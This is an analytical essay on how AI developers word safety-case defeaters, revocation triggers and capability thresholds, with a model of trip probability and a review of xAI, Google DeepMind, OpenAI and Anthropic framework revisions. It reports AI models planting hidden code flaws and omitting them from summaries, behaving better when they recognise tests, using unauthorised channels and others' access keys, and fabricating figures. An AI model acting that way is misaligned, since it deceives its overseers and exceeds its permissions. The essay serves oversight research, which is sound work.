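# Gaming and Vagueness in the Defeaters and Revocation Triggers That AI Developers Choose

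## What are defeaters and revocation triggers, and who chooses them?

A defeater is an observation or argument that, if it held, would remove the support for a claim. A revocation trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that requires someone to withdraw a claim, an approval or a deployment. Both come up when a company that builds advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, argues that a model is safe enough to use, and an auditor or regulator asks what would show the argument to be wrong. The company usually chooses the defeaters and triggers itself. It may, even unintentionally, choose ones that are so narrow, so hard to observe or so vaguely worded that nobody ever has to act on them.

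### Claims, arguments and evidence

When a developer sets out such an argument in full, it is called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) connects its spread to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules gave firms little reason to assess thoroughly whether their systems were safe. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise. The developer also has to say what "safe enough" means. One sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year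 of an event that kills a thousand people or more.

A safety case contains claims (statements about the system and its surroundings), evidence (test results, records, analyses) and arguments (inferences from evidence to claims and from smaller claims to larger ones). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if criminals use an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. The argument splits this into monitoring that detects the attack within one day, staff who revise the safety case within five more, and a shutdown within one more. The whole process fits within seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends, so the fragment includes that assumption as a separate claim. The evidence for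 the shutdown step is a successful drill, which supports the claim only if people would behave the same way in a real emergency.

Suppose a developer's engineers use a coding model inside the company. The developer's safety case includes an alignment claim, meaning a claim that a model does not pursue aims its developer did not intend. Here the claim is that the coding model does not pursue hidden aims in internal use. The developer cites tests in which the model could have sabotaged code or evaded monitoring but did neither, along with several months of clean logs from ordinary work. The developer argues that a model with hidden aims would have shown them in the tests or the logs. It also promises to withdraw the claim "if credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour emerges".

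### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

The vocabulary comes from philosophy, where H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" from law in 1948. Reasoning is defeasible when new information can force someone to give up the conclusion without giving up any of the premises. In the standard example, which Pollock uses in *Defeasible Reasoning*, a traveller has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. She then sees a black swan in Australia, which shows that her conclusion is false even though her earlier observations were correct.

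John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, called the black swan a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny the conclusion. A rebutting defeater need not be proof. If an ornithologist named Herbert tells the traveller that some swans are not white, his word also rebuts her conclusion, though he could be mistaken. Suppose that Simon, whom she trusts, then warns her that Herbert is incompetent. This gives her a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. It attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives a simpler example. A thing that looks red is probably red, but once we learn that red lamps are shining on it, its appearance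 is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be.

For the coding model, a rebutting defeater would be a log of the model planting a flaw in the company's code and hiding it from the reviewer. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the model can tell a test from real work. The claim might still be true, and nobody would have caught the model doing anything wrong. But the clean test results would lose most of their value as evidence, because a model with hidden aims would also behave well in a test it recognised. The developer's promise mentions only behaviour, so it fits the first discovery far better than the second.

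Pollock adds that rebutting defeat runs in both directions, while undercutting defeat does not. In practice, a developer can respond to one bad log by citing ten thousand good ones and arguing about the balance of evidence, but running more tests of the same sort would not address the problem if the model were found to recognise tests.

Safety engineers have adopted the distinction, but they do not all draw it the same way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps the two kinds. Barrett and colleagues add a third, "undermining" defeaters, for problems with the quality of the evidence, such as incomplete logs, and reserve "undercutting" for faults in the inference. The finer division rarely matters much to someone deciding whether to withdraw a claim, since undermining and undercutting defeaters both remove the claim's support and leave its truth unknown.

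### What Assurance 2.0 does with a doubt

The most developed procedure for handling defeaters comes from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The procedure begins with a doubt, which can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) have the doubter attach it to the exact claim, inference or piece of evidence it concerns. That part of the case then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that rests on it, up to the claim that the system is safe, so the whole case remains unfinished while even one doubt is open.

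The team can refute the doubt, sustain it, or accept it as a residual doubt. If the team refutes the doubt by showing that it is false, the case stands and the doubt stays on file as a comment for later readers. If the team sustains it, the doubt was right, and the team must change the argument and possibly the system. If the team accepts it, they must write down why the remaining risk is tolerable. Suppose a colleague suspects that the coding model recognises its tests. If the team slips unmarked tests into ordinary work and finds strong evidence that the model cannot tell the two apart, it has refuted the defeater. If the model behaves noticeably better whenever it remarks that it may be in a test, the team has sustained the defeater and must find other evidence or make a weaker claim. If the results are unclear, the team may be tempted to accept the doubt as residual.

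In principle, that option is strictly limited. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the team to eliminate all but negligible risks, but somebody has to judge what is negligible, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for their seven-day fragment, which has seven components that must all hold. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, the whole has probability *p*⁷, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts, gives nearly the same figure. Under this arithmetic, a more thorough case scores worse because it has more parts. Bloomfield and Rushby trust such numbers for comparing arguments and little else. Still, a developer that accepts half a dozen "minor" doubts may have a much weaker case than it thinks.

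### From a doubt to a revocation trigger

Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters "a transient phenomenon". They are active while a team writes or examines the case, and only residual ones should remain once it is finished. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would overturn it. A developer that achieved this would not need a revocation trigger, but it is hard to see how one could achieve it for a coding model that it keeps retraining and giving new tools.

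A defeater raised during drafting concerns evidence that the team has or could get, and resolving it takes more work. A revocation trigger concerns evidence that does not exist yet. It trips when someone declares its condition met, and the developer must then give up permission to use the model, as promised. The same worry can be both a defeater and a trigger. The team that could not settle whether the coding model recognises tests might accept the doubt for now and promise to withdraw the claim if the model's conduct in tests and in unmarked work ever differs by more than a stated amount. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a template for recording defeaters, would make this step easier because it has a field for the assumption behind each judgement, so a reviewer can call for a reassessment when the assumption stops holding.

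Published examples of such conditions vary in how much judgement they require. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, plus a set amount of further training, and must prepare a new safety case once either allowance runs out. Checking the training allowance only requires reading a log. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems, would let the issuer suspend or revoke a certificate after a material incident, when the evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, when the system outgrows its approved scope, or when regulators change their thresholds. The clause about inaccurate evidence is an administrative version of Pollock's second kind of defeater. People can disagree at length about whether an incident is "material".

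Such conditions are easy to neglect if the case exists mainly to get a model released. Feakins and colleagues make roughly that complaint about the AI literature. Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they scrap the system, whereas writers on AI have concentrated on the decision to deploy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise recommends that the case say what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

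### Capability thresholds

Developers have published far more about capability thresholds, a related kind of commitment, than about defeaters and revocation triggers. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, report or stop. Most frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on severe risks, rely on these thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold meant that stronger safeguards were due. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran evaluations against it and decided that Astra had met it.

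A capability threshold is very close in form to a revocation trigger. For both, the developer sets a condition and a consequence in advance, and someone later has to decide whether the condition has been met. But a threshold concerns what a model can do, while a revocation trigger concerns whether an argument still holds. The invented coding model could become twice as skilled without acquiring a hidden aim, or it could acquire one in a minor round of retraining that left its skills unchanged. Reaching a threshold is also, in a sense, a success, since the company was trying to build a more capable model. Tripping a revocation trigger means admitting that an argument the company relied on has failed.

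Some safety cases argue that a model is harmless because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. In those cases, crossing a capability threshold can itself be a rebutting defeater. Rising ability can also undercut a claim that the model is aligned, since a more capable model may be better at recognizing a test.

How developers revise their thresholds is therefore indirect evidence of how they would treat defeaters. The same companies set both under the same commercial pressures, and they publish their thresholds, so anyone can compare versions. Alignment defeaters have no comparable public record. The comparison could mislead in either direction. Thresholds are probably better drafted than defeaters, because skills are easier to measure than aims. But a threshold can delay a valuable product, so developers may face more pressure to loosen it than to loosen a defeater deep in an internal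 safety case.

### Who writes the sentence, who checks it and what should follow

In the arrangement that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. For a coding model in internal use, all of these people may well work for the same company. The team that wrote the rest of the case, and wants it to succeed, would also write the sentence about "credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour". Barrett, Fox and colleagues regard that bias as normal and compare the team to a defence lawyer. Unlike a defence lawyer, though, the team also chooses which evidence would reopen the case. To counter the bias, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that the team search the case for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues who had no part in it and then outsiders.

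Outside checking has begun on a small scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring at the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). New laws in California and the European Union also affect what developers must document, although OpenAI (2026) still treats its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

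The invented example is somewhat tidier than current practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The most similar published example is also fictional. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) imagines a robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots working beside people, and asks what would happen if the agent schemed, that is, covertly pursued its own aims. The paper notes that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, and that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

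Suppose the trigger in the invented case trips, and the developer withdraws the claim that the model has no hidden aims. By the rule in Assurance 2.0, every claim that rested on it is then unsupported, including the claim that internal use is safe enough. Whoever approved that use should suspend or restrict it until there is a new case. But the developer promised only to withdraw the claim. Taking the model away from the engineers depends on a separate rule that ties permission to the case, which the company may or may not have. Companies can take this step. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model after failures that its tests before deployment had missed. Even if the company withdraws the model promptly, code that the agent wrote earlier is already running in shipped products, which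 is one of the difficulties that the robotics scenario raises.

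## How can a defeater be worded so that it never trips?

Suppose the invented coding model does have a hidden aim. In its third week of internal use, it plants a flaw in the company's code and leaves this out of its summary for the reviewer. The developer has promised to withdraw its alignment claim "if credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour emerges". That promise has an effect only if its wording covers what the model did, someone with a duty to report it sees it, and whoever makes the ruling agrees that it counts. If any of these conditions fails, the claim stands and the developer has not broken its promise.

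A narrow defeater leaves out most of the ways in which the claim could be false. An unobservable one refers to an event that nobody can observe, or that becomes visible only after the harm. An ambiguous one relies on words such as "credible" or "serious", which the developer interprets. A developer can write any of these by accident, and they protect a false claim just as well as deliberate ones do.

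### The chance that a defeater trips

The three failures combine by multiplication:

T = c × o × r

T is the chance that the defeater trips within some period, such as a year, if the claim is false. Coverage, c, is the share of the ways the claim could be false that the wording includes, weighted by likelihood. Observability, o, is the chance that someone obliged to report a covered event sees it, and r is the chance that whoever rules on an observed event decides that it counts. Each factor is conditional on the previous step, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

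Suppose the developer's promise covers half of the likely kinds of hidden aim, because the other half would show only in small or deniable ways. Nobody has a particular duty to search the logs, so someone notices one covered event in five. The developer accepts half of the reports it receives. Then T = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so a false claim has a 95% chance of surviving the year, even though none of the three figures looks scandalous by itself.

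T can never be larger than the smallest of its factors, so perfecting one of them does little good. If the company reviewed its logs so well that o rose to 1, T would still be only 0.25. With this sentence, even ten years without the defeater tripping could not bring T above 0.25. More time gives reviewers more chances to notice something, but it does not widen the wording, and it does not improve the rulings if the developer reads "serious" the same way every time.

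### What silence is worth

A developer whose defeater has not tripped will naturally cite that as evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on T, the probability that the defeater trips if the claim is false. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, each with a 20% chance of being false, and assume for now that the defeater never trips when the claim is true. About 200 of the claims are false. If T is 0.05, the defeater trips for 10 of them, leaving 190 false claims among the 990 whose defeaters have not tripped, or about 19%. If T is 0.9, it trips for 180, leaving 20 false claims among 820, or about 2.4%.

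In general, if p is the initial chance that the claim is false, the chance that it is false after a period in which the defeater does not trip is p(1 − T) / (1 − pT). The weak defeater reduces a 20% doubt by less than one percentage point. An auditor would learn almost nothing from hearing that the trigger had been in place all year and had never tripped, although this sounds reassuring.

False alarms make a defeater's silence, meaning that it hasn't tripped, less informative. If the weak defeater trips for 5% of true claims as well as 5% of false ones, silence is equally likely in both cases, and the doubt stays at 20%. A defeater is useful only to the extent that it trips more often for false claims than for true ones. A T of 0.9 is also hard to reach, because three equal factors would each have to be about 0.97.

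### Precise but narrow

Suppose that the developer, stung by complaints about vagueness, rewrites its promise with a number:

> The developer will withdraw the claim if the model disables its monitor in more than one in twenty runs of the company's sabotage test.

Two people who read the test results would almost always agree on whether this had happened. But the model that planted a flaw in week three never touched its monitor. A model could also leak data, slip its own preferences into its successor's training or deliberately do poor safety research without tripping this defeater. A model that could recognise the sabotage test would leave the monitor alone during the test and might disable it somewhere else. The sentence scores close to 1 on observability and ruling, and perhaps 0.05 on coverage.

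xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, set a limit of this kind in a framework it published in December 2025. One of the risks the framework addressed was loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. xAI's stated criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response under pressure to lie, to measure whether the model will contradict the answer it otherwise gives.

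The limit is generous, since a model could lie in 49 of every 100 cases and still pass. Tightening it to one in a hundred would help less than one might expect, because a model with a hidden aim in its coding work has no reason to lie about unrelated matters when a test question pushes it to, and it might score perfectly. A model with no hidden aims, on the other hand, might fail because it too readily does what a prompt asks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is perhaps slightly too strong, because if a model lies readily under pressure, its developer has less reason to trust its reports on its own work. But many steps separate such lying from loss of control, and xAI did not explain them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI had not tied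 the number to any particular threat scenario or safeguard.

xAI also warned, in the same document, that a model may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test. That applies to MASK as much as to any other benchmark. And because MASK is public, a developer could train a model until it passed, without much effect on what the model does elsewhere.

Low coverage can also damage the ruling. When a number measures the wrong thing, the developer has a fairly good argument for ignoring it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. In the model card, the document that reports a model's test results, xAI reasoned that people would use it for programming and not as a general assistant, so its MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit then in force made no exception for coding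 models. Still, xAI's reasoning was not absurd, since MASK measures something remote from programming.

Regulators who ask for measurable thresholds therefore solve only part of the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as calling for risk tiers that "are measurable". It also quotes California's law, which requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. A limit on MASK scores is measurable and easy to describe, but the requirements, as METR quotes them, would not make anyone check how many of the routes to disaster the limit covers.

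### Events that nobody is placed to see

The developer could go to the other extreme and try to cover everything:

> The developer will withdraw the claim if the model has an aim that it would act on once nobody was monitoring it.

This wording covers every case, because it simply negates the claim. But logs don't record what a model would do if nobody were looking. The developer would need to name an observable sign of the hidden aim, and it has not. A more practical team might write that it will withdraw the claim if code sabotaged by the model causes a serious failure at a customer's site. People would certainly notice the failure, but they might not trace it to the model, and by then the customer would have suffered the harm that the safety case was supposed to rule out.

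Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold with a similar timing problem. One of its "critical capability levels" concerns models that speed up AI research. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has, as a result, become substantially faster than its historical rate. At that point Google DeepMind recommends much stronger protection against theft of the model. If the definition is read literally, nobody can declare the level reached until the acceleration has happened. Someone then has to show that this model caused it, when AI progress is already hard to measure on its own.

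The company can still act sooner, because it sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it may use information about its own research progress as well as formal tests. These help, but they are separate conditions with their own wording. The next level up avoids the difficulty, in large part because it says "can" instead of "has been used to". It applies when a model *can* fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, and a company can test for that before the model has changed anything.

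In other cases the event is visible, but nobody has the job of looking where it happens. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. A defeater that depended on outsiders noticing odd behaviour could not have tripped until someone visited the wiki. If it had depended on the company's own staff instead, it would have needed a rule obliging them to report what they knew.

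*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more incidents, which OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to trade answers between supposedly separate training runs. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not get the data it wanted. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the six were observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, that incident went unnoticed for at least four months.

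xAI has relied partly on the public to watch its models. In its 2025 framework it pointed out that Grok answers people openly on the social network X, where anyone can comment on what it does. This probably works for flattery or crude falsehoods. It would not reveal a flaw that a coding agent had planted in a private codebase, and xAI itself observed that most use of AI is private, which limits what outside reports can pick up.

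### Words that the developer interprets

The developer's original sentence is the ambiguous version. Suppose a reviewer finds the flaw from the third week and reports it. The team could reply that the evidence is not credible, because the log is incomplete and the model may have mentioned the flaw in a missing part. It could say that the behaviour was not serious, because the reviewer found the flaw before anyone shipped the code. Or it could call the behaviour an ordinary bug, since models make mistakes and write careless summaries. Any of these replies might be correct. But the team wants to be right, and the wording gives it no way to find out if it is wrong. "Emerges" is also vague, because it doesn't specify who has to know about the evidence or whether anyone has to look for it.

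Google DeepMind uses similar language to set out when it will repeat the full assessment of a model it has updated. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company must believe that this "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. This is nearly a definition of a defeater, and Google DeepMind deserves credit for mentioning the justification at all. But each condition contains the word "material" or "materially", and the second depends on what the company believes.

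The rule is also narrow. Suppose researchers discover that the current version of a model can recognise its tests. The discovery undercuts much of the evidence, but the rule does not apply because the model's capabilities have not increased. The company would have to rely on another passage, under which safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring". That passage is broad, but it sets no condition under which anyone must update a safety case.

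The word "may" is a more serious defect than a vague adjective. If the developer has promised only that it may act, no consequence is ever required, and strictly speaking T is zero. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has both defects. xAI may temporarily shut a system down if it determines that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk". A material increase in risk would not count if xAI considered it justified, and even if it did count, xAI could leave the system on.

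The same document no longer contains the MASK limit or a companion limit from 2025, which required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark. xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It doesn't name the benchmarks or state the risk tiers it refers to, though it may have given regulators more detail. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI has therefore replaced the MASK limit, which was precise and narrow, with a broad and ambiguous condition.

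Google DeepMind's alert thresholds raise a different worry about rulings, because the company can change a threshold after a model reaches it. If the company concludes that the risks are still acceptable and that the model is far from the critical level, its response may include updating the alert threshold. There are honest reasons to do this, since people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off much too early.

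One of Google DeepMind's thresholds uses vague words much better. It covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the details of its own situation. A model reaches this level when its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". "Significantly" is as vague as "materially", but here doubt counts towards tripping the threshold. A team that argued that the evidence was mixed would be conceding that the model had reached the level. If the wording were "credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour", the same argument would let the team claim that the threshold hadn't been met. Google DeepMind commits to periodically assessing the misalignment risk from models at this level, including the risk from some uses inside the company.

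### A sentence that could trip

A version that avoided all three failures would be longer and less comfortable to sign. For the invented coding model, it might read:

> The developer will suspend the claim, and any permission that rests on it, within two working days if:
>
> (a) the model, in a test or in real work, conceals or misreports something it did, or uses an unauthorised account, credential or channel;
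>
> (b) over any month, the model breaks its instructions at least twice as often in unmarked trials as in tests it could recognise;
>
> (c) reviewers fail to read their weekly sample of 500 work sessions, or find incomplete logs for any of those sessions; or
>
> (d) anyone reports another reason to doubt the claim, and a panel from outside the team does not reject it, with written reasons, within ten working days.

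The planted flaw falls under (a), whether or not it did any damage. Clause (b) is an undercutting defeater that adds more coverage than it may seem to. A model that hides its aims well will leave few logs of bad behaviour, so conditions that depend on them may never trip. But if it hides its aims by behaving better in tests, the difference between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary work may reveal them. Clause (c) prevents the developer from benefiting from a year without trips if nobody looked for problems. Clause (d) covers unforeseen cases, using the borrowed idea that an unresolved doubt should count as a trip.

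The table compares the four wordings. The values of c, o and r are guesses, meant only to show how the failures work. The last column again starts from a 20% chance that the claim is false and assumes no false alarms.

| Wording | c | o | r | T | Chance that the claim is false after a year of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables its monitor in more than one in twenty test runs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 19% |
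| Has an aim it would act on if nobody was monitoring | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 19% |
| "Credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 19% |
| The four-clause version | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.513 | 11% |

The first three sentences are worded very differently but are about equally worthless. The long version is much better, yet it removes only about half of the doubt. Its weakest factor is observability, which wording can improve only up to a point. Even if a contract requires people to read 500 sessions a week, they may still miss a subtle flaw in one of them.

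The long version would also produce false alarms. Models sometimes hide mistakes, as Fried and Sabin report of models that OpenAI was training, and they can do so without having hidden aims. Suppose that the four clauses would trip within a year for 30% of true claims, a figure that may well be too low. Doubt about the claim would then rise from 20% to only about 30% if a clause tripped, and fall to about 15% if none did. A trip would be a good reason to suspend the claim and investigate, but a poor reason to abandon it for good. Some of these trips would be warranted even though the claim was true. If clause (b) trips because the model recognises its tests, the developer's argument has failed even if the model turns out to be harmless.

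A developer who sees those figures might word the defeater more narrowly to save everyone trouble, which is an honest motive and, I suspect, a common one. Making the consequence milder is usually a better remedy. A team that expects to lose its model permanently after one bad log will write a defeater that no log can satisfy. If it expects to lose the model for only a week, it has less to fear from a sensitive defeater.

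### When loose wording is worth having

Developers have a serious argument for keeping their conditions loose, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Clause (a) is easy to write now that OpenAI has described models using a software repository as a message board. A year earlier, hardly anyone would have thought to mention unauthorised channels, and a list of forbidden acts written then would probably have missed the dormant German wiki too. A phrase like "serious misaligned behaviour" could have covered both.

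Microsoft has made the general case for qualitative thresholds most openly. In a passage that METR quotes, it says they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Microsoft likewise says that it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be flexible and durable, and that it expects to revise it significantly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object to phrases such as "as appropriate" but accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain.

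Loose wording raises coverage but also the risk of a wrong ruling. Suppose a loose defeater covers 90% of the ways a claim could be false, while a precise one covers 30% and gets the right ruling 95% of the time. If both are equally observable, the loose one has the higher T as long as the developer rules against itself in at least 32% of the cases where it should. If the precise defeater covers only 5%, as a limit on a single remote benchmark might, that threshold falls to just over 5%.

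By this arithmetic, xAI may not have lost much protection when it replaced its MASK limit with overall judgement. xAI may now re-evaluate a model, among other occasions, when there is any reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has "materially changed". That would include discovering that the model recognises its tests, which the MASK limit did not cover. But outsiders can no longer check whether the condition has been met. A critic could compare the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 with a published limit and object. Nobody outside xAI can do the same with a material change, so outsiders cannot estimate r. When a developer using such wording stays silent, they can rely only on its reputation for ruling against itself.

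Loose wording is therefore defensible when someone outside the team that wants the model decides whether the defeater has tripped, and when any doubt not resolved in time counts as a trip. The defence is stronger if the loose clause sits beside precise ones, as (d) does beside (a) to (c), because the developer then cannot use its discretion to excuse cases it foresaw. The defence fails when the developer interprets the wording itself, gives no reasons and only "may" act on the result. Most of the loose wording quoted above is closer to this second case.

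OpenAI's September 2026 process for reporting misalignment partly meets these conditions. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. The wording is still loose, but it is far better with deadlines and a presumption in favour of disclosure than it would be without them.

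But the consequence is a public report, and no alignment claim lapses when OpenAI publishes one. Everyone who makes the ruling also works for the company. An employee who thinks it was wrong not to disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leadership, who would have much more to lose if the process could suspend a model.

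## What did AI developers change when they revised their threshold commitments?

xAI is not the only developer to have rewritten its limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done so too, and a revision can change a threshold in several ways. It can alter coverage, observability or the ruling, which together decide whether the threshold trips when it should. It can also leave all of these alone and alter the consequence, so that the threshold trips as before but the developer owes less.

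Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an unusually full public history. Anthropic published it in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework, and had revised it eight times by the end of 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Anthropic removes the lower research threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for models that do AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the lower one, AI R&D-4, as the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. It defined the higher one, AI R&D-5, as a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced them with a single threshold, which a model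 reaches when Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had already been using this yardstick for AI R&D-5. In effect, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and kept the higher one, which narrowed coverage. A model that did everything a junior researcher does, but sped up AI progress by only 50%, would have crossed a threshold under the old policy but not under version 3.0.

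Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth treats doubt the same way. The new threshold trips only if Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so doubt now keeps it from tripping. This change in how doubt is treated may matter more than the change in coverage, and it is much easier to miss.

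When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said part of the reason was that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models have appeared by the time such trials finish.

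This is believable, but it explains only some of what Anthropic did. The old policy's answer to ambiguity was already to add the safeguards anyway, and Anthropic says it did this where it was unsure. The new research threshold was also no easier to interpret. Anthropic revised it twice in the next five months and conceded in the notes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

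### What Anthropic owes when the threshold trips

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model reached AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level, which made it close to a safety case built around an alignment claim. In version 3.0, a "strong argument" of this kind appears only in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also moved the duty to protect its most capable models against theft by state-level attackers into that column.

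Anthropic's Risk Reports now provide some of what the affirmative case would have provided. Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months, whether or not any threshold has been triggered. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. Even before the rewrite, it had promised reports on sabotage risk for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it did not want to rely solely on its own judgments about AI R&D-4. Outsiders will probably learn more from regular reports than from a threshold that has not been triggered. But Anthropic had to explain in the affirmative case how it had made the risk acceptable, whereas in a Risk Report it can conclude that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

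Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

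Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic do so if a rival had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, which is an ordinary event in a competitive industry. The clause was in a footnote, and many people read the pause as binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

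Version 3.4 still obliges Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither duty applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. Both duties also depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic may be unable to observe, and it admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the duties apply.

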